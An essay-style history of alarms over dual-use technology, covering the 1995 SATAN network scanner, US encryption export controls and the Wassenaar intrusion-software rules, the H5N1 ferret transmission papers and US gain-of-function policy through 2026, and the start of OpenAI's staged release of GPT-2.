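In 1995 people became alarmed about a program before its release. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, two security specialists, had written the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN), which checked computers on a network for known weaknesses. They planned to release it free to anyone on 5 April.

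Their earlier paper, *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, had argued that administrators should examine their own systems as an intruder would. It opens with a boy in a dark room trying obvious passwords on military computers, much like the hero of *WarGames*. SATAN could check a whole network automatically. If it found an old version of a mail program with a known flaw, for example, it would report the flaw and offer a tutorial on it. Venema (1995) wrote in *satan*, the message in which he posted the program, that it reported problems "without actually exploiting them". Governments later faced the same distinction between finding a flaw and using it when they tried to control trade in hacking tools.

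Critics still worried, because an intruder could use the same report. Anderson (1995), a worried internet user, wrote in *SATAN is coming April 5th. Have you read about it?*, "Its great for administrators and hackers alike". He thought it even worse that most of the program worked without special privileges on the computer running it. The program's name added to the alarm, and newspapers compared the release to handing out guns or rocket launchers. SATAN searched for flaws that specialists already knew about, but it let a beginner look for them on hundreds of machines.

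Farmer and Venema released SATAN in stages. Under the schedule in *Satan-where to find it*, a 1995 collection of emails, selected experts received a copy on 24 February and major sites received one on 15 March, when the public could also read the documentation. Defenders therefore knew what SATAN would look for three weeks before most potential attackers could run it. The CERT Coordination Center tested an early version and published a warning, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the public release. The Energy Department's response team issued its own guide, Fisher's *A Look at SATAN*.

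The predicted wave of break-ins did not come. Nobody kept a reliable count of intrusions, so some attackers may have used SATAN unnoticed. The warnings may also have prevented some harm by persuading administrators to repair their systems before 5 April. The critics were right that intruders could use the tool, but wrong to assume that intruders would benefit more than defenders, because skilled intruders could already find these flaws and many administrators had never looked for them.

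The alarm faded without a law against scanners. Other programmers built on SATAN or wrote replacements, including Nessus, which appeared in 1998 and became one of the most widely used security tools. Today the payment card industry requires many businesses that accept cards to have their networks scanned every three months.

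## Export controls on encryption and hacking tools, 1991 to 2021

When Farmer and Venema put SATAN on the internet in April 1995, anyone in the world could download it, and the US government did not object. At the time, federal prosecutors were deciding whether to charge the American programmer Phil Zimmermann because his free program for encrypting messages had spread abroad in much the same way. US law treated encryption as a weapon of war. Twenty years later, officials tried to extend export law to hacking tools as well. They had good reasons both times, but they were using rules designed for tanks and radar.

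### Licences, lists and deemed exports

An export control requires exporters to get a government licence before sending goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. The exporter tells officials what the item can do, who will receive it and why. Officials may approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a promise not to resell. Exporters who proceed without a licence risk fines and prison.

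In the 1990s the United States had two main export control lists, the State Department's Munitions List for weapons and the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Most encryption for keeping messages secret was on the Munitions List. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, the State Department had no deadline for deciding on an export application and could refuse it on general grounds, and no court could review the decision. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds for a refusal and let exporters ship many items without prior approval.

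The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a shipment abroad, called a *deemed export*. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described rules under which a conversation or a look at a document could count as a release. If an engineer in Chicago explains a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa, the engineer has exported it to Brazil and needs the same licence as a company that posts the drawings to São Paulo. Export law can therefore apply to research as well as trade. The Netherlands required a licence for a paper on bird flu in 2012, and the US government applied export controls to an AI model in 2026.

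Software is hard to control under this system. A customs officer can find a tank, but as the National Research Council pointed out, a disk that holds an encryption program looks like any other disk, and the sender can use a telephone line instead. Perfect copies cost almost nothing to make, so one copy can supply a whole country, and the governments the United States most wanted to spy on were the least likely to worry about piracy. American companies could also lawfully avoid the rules by selling a product without encryption to a foreign firm that would then add its own.

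Export law can still slow the spread of software, because most people use whatever comes with their products. Large companies have too much to lose from breaking the law, so they will weaken their products if the law requires it. Software controls therefore restrict well-known companies and their ordinary customers the most, and determined opponents the least, since they need only one copy.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

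Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. It was almost entirely a government field until the 1970s. By the early 1990s banks, software companies and private citizens wanted it too, and the NSA expected to lose intelligence as encryption spread.

The government's fear of encryption was reasonable. A State Department official told the court in the Bernstein case that encryption had hidden military communications throughout history and could also protect terrorists and drug smugglers. According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to intercept less in the long run whatever they did. Export controls could delay this loss, and they gave the government an early look at new products because companies had to submit them for review.

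Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991. It let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email so strongly that, as far as outsiders knew, no intelligence agency could read it. Other people put the program on the internet, and copies soon appeared abroad. In 1993 Zimmermann became the target of a federal investigation for exporting munitions without a licence (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*). Prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and a conviction could not have recalled their copies.

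The rules also treated printed code differently from code on disk. In 1994 officials let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook that contained complete encryption programs, but told him he needed a licence to export the same programs on a disk. Supporters of PGP later printed its source code in books, took them to Europe and scanned the pages to recreate the working program.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which people could choose to use to encrypt their telephone calls. Each chip would have its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen. Under this arrangement, called *key escrow*, callers would get much stronger encryption than most exportable products offered, and the police would keep the access they already had to ordinary calls.

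The scheme failed partly because it was voluntary. People who wanted privacy, including criminals, could choose encryption for which the government held no spare key. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. The NSA had designed the chip's encryption method and kept it secret, so outside experts could not properly check it.

The escrow mechanism was also flawed. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that police needed to recover the key. The receiving chip tested this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could use trial and error to find a false block that passed the test. The call would still be encrypted, but police could not recover the key. Hardly anyone outside government bought the telephones.

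The administration kept the idea of escrow and tied it to export licences. For two years from January 1997, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys.

### Forty, fifty-six and 128 bits

Much of the dispute was about key length. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Anyone who intercepts a message can try every key until one produces readable text. Whether this is practical depends on the number of keys and the speed of the computer.

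From 1992, American companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its encryption keys had no more than 40 bits. The government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) used 56 bits, and the strongest commercial products used 128. The table shows how long two machines would need to try every key. The first, an $83,000 graphics computer that an MIT student used in January 1996, tested about 830,000 keys a second. The second, built in 1998 to test keys, tested 88 billion a second.

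| Key length | Possible keys | At 830,000 a second | At 88 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the key after trying half the possibilities. Lengthening the key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work by 65,536, which a faster machine can make up for. A 128-bit key takes almost 5 billion trillion times as much work as a 56-bit one, and the 1998 machine would have needed several billion times the age of the universe to find it.

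People outside government had begun breaking 40-bit keys in 1995, when the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations for eight days to decrypt a test order sent to the software company Netscape. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, won a public contest by finding a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. That June, volunteers linking thousands of machines over the internet found a 56-bit DES key after several months of searching.

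Defenders of the limits could still argue that few criminals had thousands of computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, answered them with the 1998 machine in the table. According to the EFF, it cost less than $250,000, took less than a year to build and found a DES key in 56 hours. The designers' account, published by Rambus, gives a slightly higher speed of 92 billion keys a second, from more than 37,000 search units. At either speed, the machine was somewhat lucky to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. The EFF's *Cracking DES* records that six months later the machine and a network of volunteers' computers together tested 245 billion keys a second.

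These results badly weakened the case for export limits. A limit helped the NSA only if exported keys were short enough for it to break, but as computers became cheaper, criminal gangs and business rivals would soon be able to break the same keys. In September 1998, two months after the EFF's success, the administration agreed to let companies export 56-bit products without a promise of key recovery, though 56-bit keys were by then too short to protect anything valuable.

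### Did the encryption controls work?

The best contemporary assessment came from a National Research Council committee, which thought that "all of the various stakes are legitimate", from personal privacy to intelligence gathering. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances, and the committee thought people could debate the policy sensibly without secret information. It wanted the government to relax the controls gradually, but not abolish them, to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies. It recommended easy export for 56-bit DES, which it considered good enough for most businesses in 1996. Tech Monitor reported that the committee also opposed the aggressive promotion of key escrow.

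The committee partly agreed with both sides on whether the controls had worked. American companies made more than half of the world's sales of information technology, and few foreign firms offered products with encryption built in, so restricting American exports did slow the use of encryption abroad. One survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but many were separate programs that few people would bother to install, and some were poor. One British product, for example, accepted keys of a single character. However, American export rules could not affect the encryption that the major powers made for themselves. Most Americans did not encrypt their messages either, though they were free to, so indifference probably explained part of the low use abroad.

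The controls also weakened security in the United States. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops but limited the free version to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Many more Americans used the free version because it was easier to get. The committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

The controls probably delayed encryption abroad by some years, as intelligence officials had hoped. How much intelligence this saved is secret. The harm also lasted longer than the policy. Easily exportable products had been limited to 512-bit keys for public-key encryption, which needs much longer keys to be safe. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted 512-bit keys, so an attacker could make both ends of a connection use one and then break it.

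### Bernstein and the liberalization of 2000

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short code, even though a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a hash function. Snuffle did so in fewer than four printed pages of source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the source code, the instructions in English and his academic paper. They dropped the claim that the paper needed a licence in June 1995, four months after he sued.

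Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing system violated the First Amendment. President Clinton had meanwhile moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but Patel ruled against that department's regulations too. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one.

The government argued that it was controlling what source code could do once a computer turned it into a working program, not the ideas it expressed. The majority replied that cryptographers used source code to explain methods to one another, as mathematicians use equations, and that its practical use did not remove its protection as speech. Judge Thomas Nelson, in dissent, thought that exporting source code was more often conduct than expression. The majority objected most to the unlimited discretion of officials, who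 could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, with no firm deadline and no court review. The judges noted that the government might be able to block a publication that directly and immediately endangered national security, but the government had not claimed that Snuffle did.

The case had less legal effect than campaigners suggest when they cite it, as they often do, as the one that freed encryption. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and that the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In 2003, Judge Patel ruled that Bernstein had no standing to challenge the new rules. In April 2000, however, a different appeals court had held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

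The Commerce Department issued the new rules in January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a single technical review. They could also sell retail encryption products to foreign governments. Programmers who published source code for free on the internet only had to tell the government where it was. Exports to countries under American embargo remained banned. The lawsuits, the broken keys, foreign competition and pressure from software companies and Congress all pushed the government towards this decision, and it is hard to tell which mattered most.

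### Spyware and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments turned to export controls again after the 2011 Arab Spring uprisings in the Middle East and North Africa. This alarm began with actual harm. Documents and equipment from fallen regimes showed that Western companies had sold or offered those regimes tools to spy on their opponents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, while Privacy International and others pressed the British government to restrict such sales. Two of the best-known sellers were Gamma International, which made FinFisher, and the Italian company Hacking Team. The Register (2015) reported that both would sell to almost anyone.

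Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. The group cannot enforce its lists, and each member applies them through its own laws. In December 2013 the members added certain internet surveillance systems and tools connected with "intrusion software" to the lists.

The definition of intrusion software had two parts. The software had to be specially designed or modified to escape monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to do one of two things:

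- extract data from the device, or change data on it
- alter the normal path of a running program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also controlled the "technology" for developing it, which includes technical knowledge. A police force that buys FinFisher, for example, needs a control system to place the spyware on telephones and collect the stolen data. The drafters hoped to restrict these systems and leave researchers free to exchange samples of malicious code, but Just Security pointed out that the wording did not clearly do this.

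### The American draft of May 2015

The US government published its version on 20 May 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, would consider human rights when reviewing many of the applications. It would normally refuse licences for tools that included or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). It confirmed that the rule would cover products for penetration testing, where a company hires specialists to attack its own network. It also listed private research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them as controlled technology.

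Security researchers objected that they could not do their work without the items the draft would control. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, said in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015) that "exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities". A manufacturer may dismiss a report of a flaw until someone sends a program that exploits it. If a researcher in Texas discovered a flaw in a Finnish company's telephones, sending the company an unpublished account of how to exploit it could require a licence under the draft. So could asking an Indian colleague in the same office to check the work, since that might be a deemed export. The bureau asked companies how many deemed-export licences they would need.

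Export law does not cover published information, so the researcher could have avoided the licence by describing the flaw publicly. The draft therefore restricted a private warning to the manufacturer, the safer choice, more than it restricted publication.

Some objections to the definition itself were weaker. Bratus and colleagues argued that it would include Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to monitor and repair running software, because Detours changes the normal path of a program. But the definition also required that software be designed to escape monitoring or defeat protections, and Detours is not. Their argument about programs that generate exploits automatically was stronger. Researchers use these programs to find out which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first, and they were very close to what the members had meant to control.

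Bratus and his colleagues supported the aim of protecting dissidents. They suggested controlling software that secretly sends a person's data to someone else, since spyware is useless without this ability. *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) makes the broader criticism that officials had tried to define harmful software by its technical abilities, without considering its use. A technical definition can work for a missile engine, but a program that breaks into a dissident's telephone may use the same techniques as one that tests a bank's defences.

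The bureau received almost 300 comments and withdrew the draft. Part of the problem was specific to the United States. Hinck notes that the Commerce Department had removed exemptions that would have covered many commercial products and had added none for research. The European Union had put the same Wassenaar entry on its control list with much less uproar, so the entry's effect evidently depended a good deal on how officials applied it.

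### Katie Moussouris and the exemptions of 2017

In March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would seek to delete the intrusion software controls, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute. Wassenaar works by consensus, and other members wanted to keep the controls. The American delegation then tried to narrow the wording instead, but failed at the December 2016 meeting.

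One of its technical experts was Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and an authority on how researchers report flaws to manufacturers. SC Media reported her earlier warning that the controls would work as a "dragnet". In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, she wrote that she and another specialist, Iain Mulholland, had attended the expert meetings since June 2016 to help clarify the text. Her example was the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which locked computers around the world and demanded payment. Defenders in many countries had to exchange samples and analysis within hours, and having to get licences could have delayed them for days or weeks.

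Much of the work was on definitions. Moussouris told CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy* that some countries counted software as "technology" and others did not. In December 2017 the members agreed to three changes:

- The entry now covered tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, where the old text had covered anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
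- Technology exchanged in order to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack no longer needed a licence.
- The controls no longer covered programs that only install updates authorized by a system's owner.

Arms control rules rarely exempt technology because of its purpose. Moussouris acknowledged that specialists frown on such exemptions because an exporter can easily claim a good purpose. The members accepted that risk because they would otherwise have had to license a large part of everyday security work. Symantec, a large security company, welcomed the changes but still considered the definition of intrusion software far too broad.

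The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), companies can send these tools to most countries without a licence. They need one for many foreign governments and for most private buyers in countries such as China and Russia, though banks, hospitals and people reporting vulnerabilities there are exempt. Most "deemed exports", in which controlled technology is shared with a foreign national inside the United States, also need no licence. The general exemption does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will use a tool to break into systems without permission. The bureau expected the rule to add only 170 licence applications a year.

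The final rule does researchers far less harm than the draft, but there is little evidence that the controls achieved their human-rights aim. Hinck observes that European companies kept selling surveillance tools to authoritarian governments after 2013. A licence requirement stops such a sale only if the licensing government wants to stop it. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it a year later, after leaked company files revealed its customers. Israel was not a member of Wassenaar but adopted its lists in national law. It licensed the sales of NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware was found on the phones of journalists and activists.

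In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its rule, the Commerce Department put two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on a list of foreign firms that Americans may not supply without a licence. Officials did not have to define intrusion software, because the restriction applied to companies by name.

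## The H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011 to 2025

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told an influenza conference that a "stupid" experiment had worked. His group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. He called the result "very bad news", and newspapers quoted his remark that this was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, an article on the dispute. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had obtained a similar result. Fouchier had sent his paper to the journal Science and Kawaoka his to Nature, so both experiments were already finished when the authorities had to respond.

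### What the ferrets showed

H5N1 had been killing birds for years but seldom infected people, and most of those who caught it had probably touched sick birds. It did not spread readily between people, and some virologists thought it never would. Flu researchers often study transmission in ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They keep a healthy ferret near an infected one, so that the two share air but cannot touch, and see whether the healthy one catches the virus. Both research groups found that a small number of genetic changes let H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets.

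Ferrets are only a rough guide to how flu behaves in people, so nobody knew whether the altered viruses would spread from person to person. But the experiments made the possibility of a natural H5N1 pandemic much harder to dismiss. They also suggested which genetic changes health authorities should look for in bird viruses. Finding those changes could help authorities destroy infected flocks or start on a vaccine sooner, but a hostile government could use the same list to try to make a virus that spreads between people.

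Scientists also disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, a fatality rate of about 59 per cent. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that the virologist Peter Palese thought this rate too high because it left out people whose infections were too mild to need hospital care. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys supported a rate of 30 to 80 per cent. Even with a fatality rate of 1 or 2 per cent, a virus that spread as easily as seasonal flu could have killed many millions of people.

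### The board changes its mind

The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, its advisory panel on biological research that others could misuse. NIH had funded both studies, but the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 its members voted unanimously to recommend that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, their main fear was deliberate misuse, followed by accidents in laboratories that copied the work. The board's chair said that scientists with a legitimate need should still be able to get the details.

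In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, though they still defended the work as safe and important. They extended the pause several times and ended it in January 2013. The flu researchers already had their main result when they stopped, whereas the biologists who paused their work before Asilomar did so before anyone had carried out the experiments they feared.

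A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board reconsidered the papers, which had been revised, and recommended full publication of both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12–6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had by then made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board also heard new evidence that knowledge of particular mutations could help surveillance. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

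Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reported that the White House issued a policy on such research on 29 March, in the middle of the dispute. The policy had its origins in June 2007, when the board proposed a system of oversight that then waited more than four years for an official response, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The long wait, followed by action during the dispute, fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

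The 2012 policy covered federally funded work with any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, if researchers could reasonably expect one of seven effects, such as easier transmission. Funding agencies then had to weigh the risks and benefits. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the policy would have covered the ferret experiments when the researchers first applied for funding.

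### Could redaction have worked?

The best argument for redaction was that a journal could release details later but could not take them back, and the benefits of publishing them were uncertain. Few countries were sequencing viruses from poultry quickly enough to act on a list of mutations, so only a limited number of laboratories needed the list in the short run. The methods section would save an attacker months of trial and error even if it contained no single secret. Redaction could still delay less skilled groups, which would make it worthwhile even if it did not stop every capable state.

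Opponents replied that the main secret was already public, because Fouchier had told a conference that the experiment worked. A skilled virologist who knows that something is possible can often work out how to do it. Reviewers and colleagues had also seen the drafts. Someone would have had to decide which flu laboratories could see the missing pages, including those in countries where H5N1 was spreading, and then stop hundreds of readers from passing them on. No government or international body had a system for this. American export law made it harder still because, like the later draft rule on hacking tools, it could require a licence to share the pages privately but not to publish them.

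The opponents of redaction were probably right about these two papers. Redaction might have worked if a system for sharing the redacted details had existed and the authors had kept quiet, but by December 2011 it was too late for either. Their argument is weaker as a general rule, because a future result might be both unexpected and not yet announced. It is better to intervene before the experiment, and most later American rules have applied to funding.

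### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government instead used export controls, telling Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his manuscript to Science. European export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier thought his paper qualified. He applied under protest in April 2012, and the government granted the licence within days.

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that the work was not just basic research, because it had a practical aim, and that judges should read the exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to prevent the spread of weapons. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, which left European virologists without a clear answer on when a paper needs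 a licence. Under its reading of the rules, the Dutch government could stop publication, which the American board could not, but in this case officials used that power only to approve a paper the board had already cleared.

### Accidents and a funding pause

In February 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a stricter framework for experiments like Fouchier's. Officials above NIH had to approve each experiment, which also had to meet seven conditions. Epstein considers the first condition the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. It allowed researchers to make a virus only if it could also arise in nature. Studying a virus that would never otherwise exist risks an escape and offers little protection, because the laboratory is the only likely source of an outbreak.

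In 2014 the public learned that federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be dead, left smallpox virus in forgotten vials for decades and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more transmissible. They still had signal value in Kasperson and colleagues' sense, because they happened at NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where people would expect the best precautions.

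One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and compared them with those of safer methods. Another, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that laboratories could do the work safely and that nobody could predict its benefits well enough for such a calculation. The retired judge Ehrlich (2014) found in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on oversight.

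On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Agencies could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, observed that the debate had largely moved from misuse to accidents. Redacting a paper might hinder a terrorist but does not prevent a laboratory leak, so the two dangers call for different remedies.

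### The framework of 2017

The pause lasted more than three years. It ended for the health department in December 2017, when it adopted a framework based on a review by the biosecurity board. The new rules applied based on what an experiment was expected to produce rather than which virus it started with, so even work on a harmless animal virus could be covered. An experiment needed departmental review if researchers could reasonably expect it to enhance a pathogen so that it would likely be highly virulent and spread widely and uncontrollably among people.

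This definition was better than a list of viruses, but it left a lot to judgement. The department reviewed only four proposals in seven years, approving two with changes, funding part of the third and rejecting the fourth. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein thinks either they misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work was escaping review.

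Covid-19 made the weakness a public issue. NIH had helped fund experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. The agency had decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied, though it told the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from the pandemic virus to have become it. There is no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with an infected animal.

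At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul used the term to mean research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it to mean research that required review under the 2017 framework. In biology, it can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property.

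### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the separate rules into one policy, to take effect a year later. Epstein's main criticism is that the new policy dropped the No Blue Sky principle, so officials could approve a virus unlike anything in nature if they judged the potential benefits large enough. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was then unclear whether the older policies still applied.

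The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and set three main deadlines. Officials missed the first two by many months, and the third task was still unfinished when the replacement policy appeared:

| Due | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2025 | New rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA | Issued 5 November 2026 |
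| 2 September 2025 | Replacement for the 2024 policy | Dated 20 July 2026 |
| 1 November 2025 | Strategy for research without federal money, with a proposal for any new law needed | Left to a working group in July 2026 |

The suspension also went badly. In July 2025 NIH stopped funding 40 projects. Many were on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none were on viruses. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) reported that even opponents of gain-of-function work criticized the list. One of them, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report the projects that mattered.

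The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for biological-agent research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include easier transmission and a change in the species a virus can infect, so the ban would almost certainly cover the ferret experiments. An independent federal body must review borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH kept the suspended projects on hold until its own rules were ready, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

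CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, a founder of the Cambridge Working Group, had wanted tighter rules for more than a decade. He thought this version might prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

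### Why the alarm keeps returning

The alarm began with the ferret experiments in 2011 and returned after accidents in 2014 and a pandemic in 2020. The later events revived an old disagreement about whether the knowledge gained from making a dangerous virus is worth the risk of making it, but they did not show that the ferret experiments had been more dangerous than people thought. The government commissioned a formal risk-benefit analysis during the 2014 pause, but it did not end the argument, because the risk depends on very rare accidents and the benefit on discoveries nobody has made yet.

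Officials mostly responded by rewriting the previous rules, a pattern like the one Peters and Hogwood found in federal agencies. The 2026 policy replaced those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, the last of which never went into operation. Each version changed which experiments needed review or who reviewed them, and researchers had little time to learn one version before officials replaced it.

Every version also depended mainly on federal money, because the executive branch cannot control privately funded laboratories without authority from Congress. The new DNA rules have the same gap. They require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and they take full effect in October 2027. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone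 else?* that a company that sells only to private customers can ignore the rules. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier.

Limits on publication, the subject of the original dispute, remain largely voluntary. The 2026 policy requires researchers to plan how to manage sensitive information and when to alert a journal, but it suggests only that editors "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts. Its ban does not cover purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution of concern.

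## AI misuse warnings from GPT-2 to the end of 2025

In February 2019 the research laboratory OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-2, a computer program that wrote passable English and that others might abuse. The editors of Science and Nature had faced much the same decision about publishing research in 2011. OpenAI held back the full version. Over the next seven years, developers and scientists also warned that AI could help people make chemical weapons, start pandemics and break into computers. Most of these warnings led to no new rules. The alarm of 2023 did lead to a presidential order, but the order lasted less than fifteen months.

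### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 was a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it continued in the same style, sometimes for more than a page. It wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water.

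OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI therefore released only a small version of GPT-2 at first, to give people time to discuss what to do. It called this decision an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong and expected that some researchers could build their own copy of the model.

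OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, according to The Next Web. On 14 February, a burst of stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the results early, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw the events as deliberate hype, while people working on AI policy mostly approved.

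The charge that OpenAI had hyped the danger of GPT-2 was partly fair. Its staff later explained that they were worried about text generators in general and did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous. But the announcement had mixed the general worry with the discussion of GPT-2, and most headlines did not separate them.

In May OpenAI adopted a *staged release*, publishing larger versions step by step and sharing the largest with selected partners for study. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found each version's writing:

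| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

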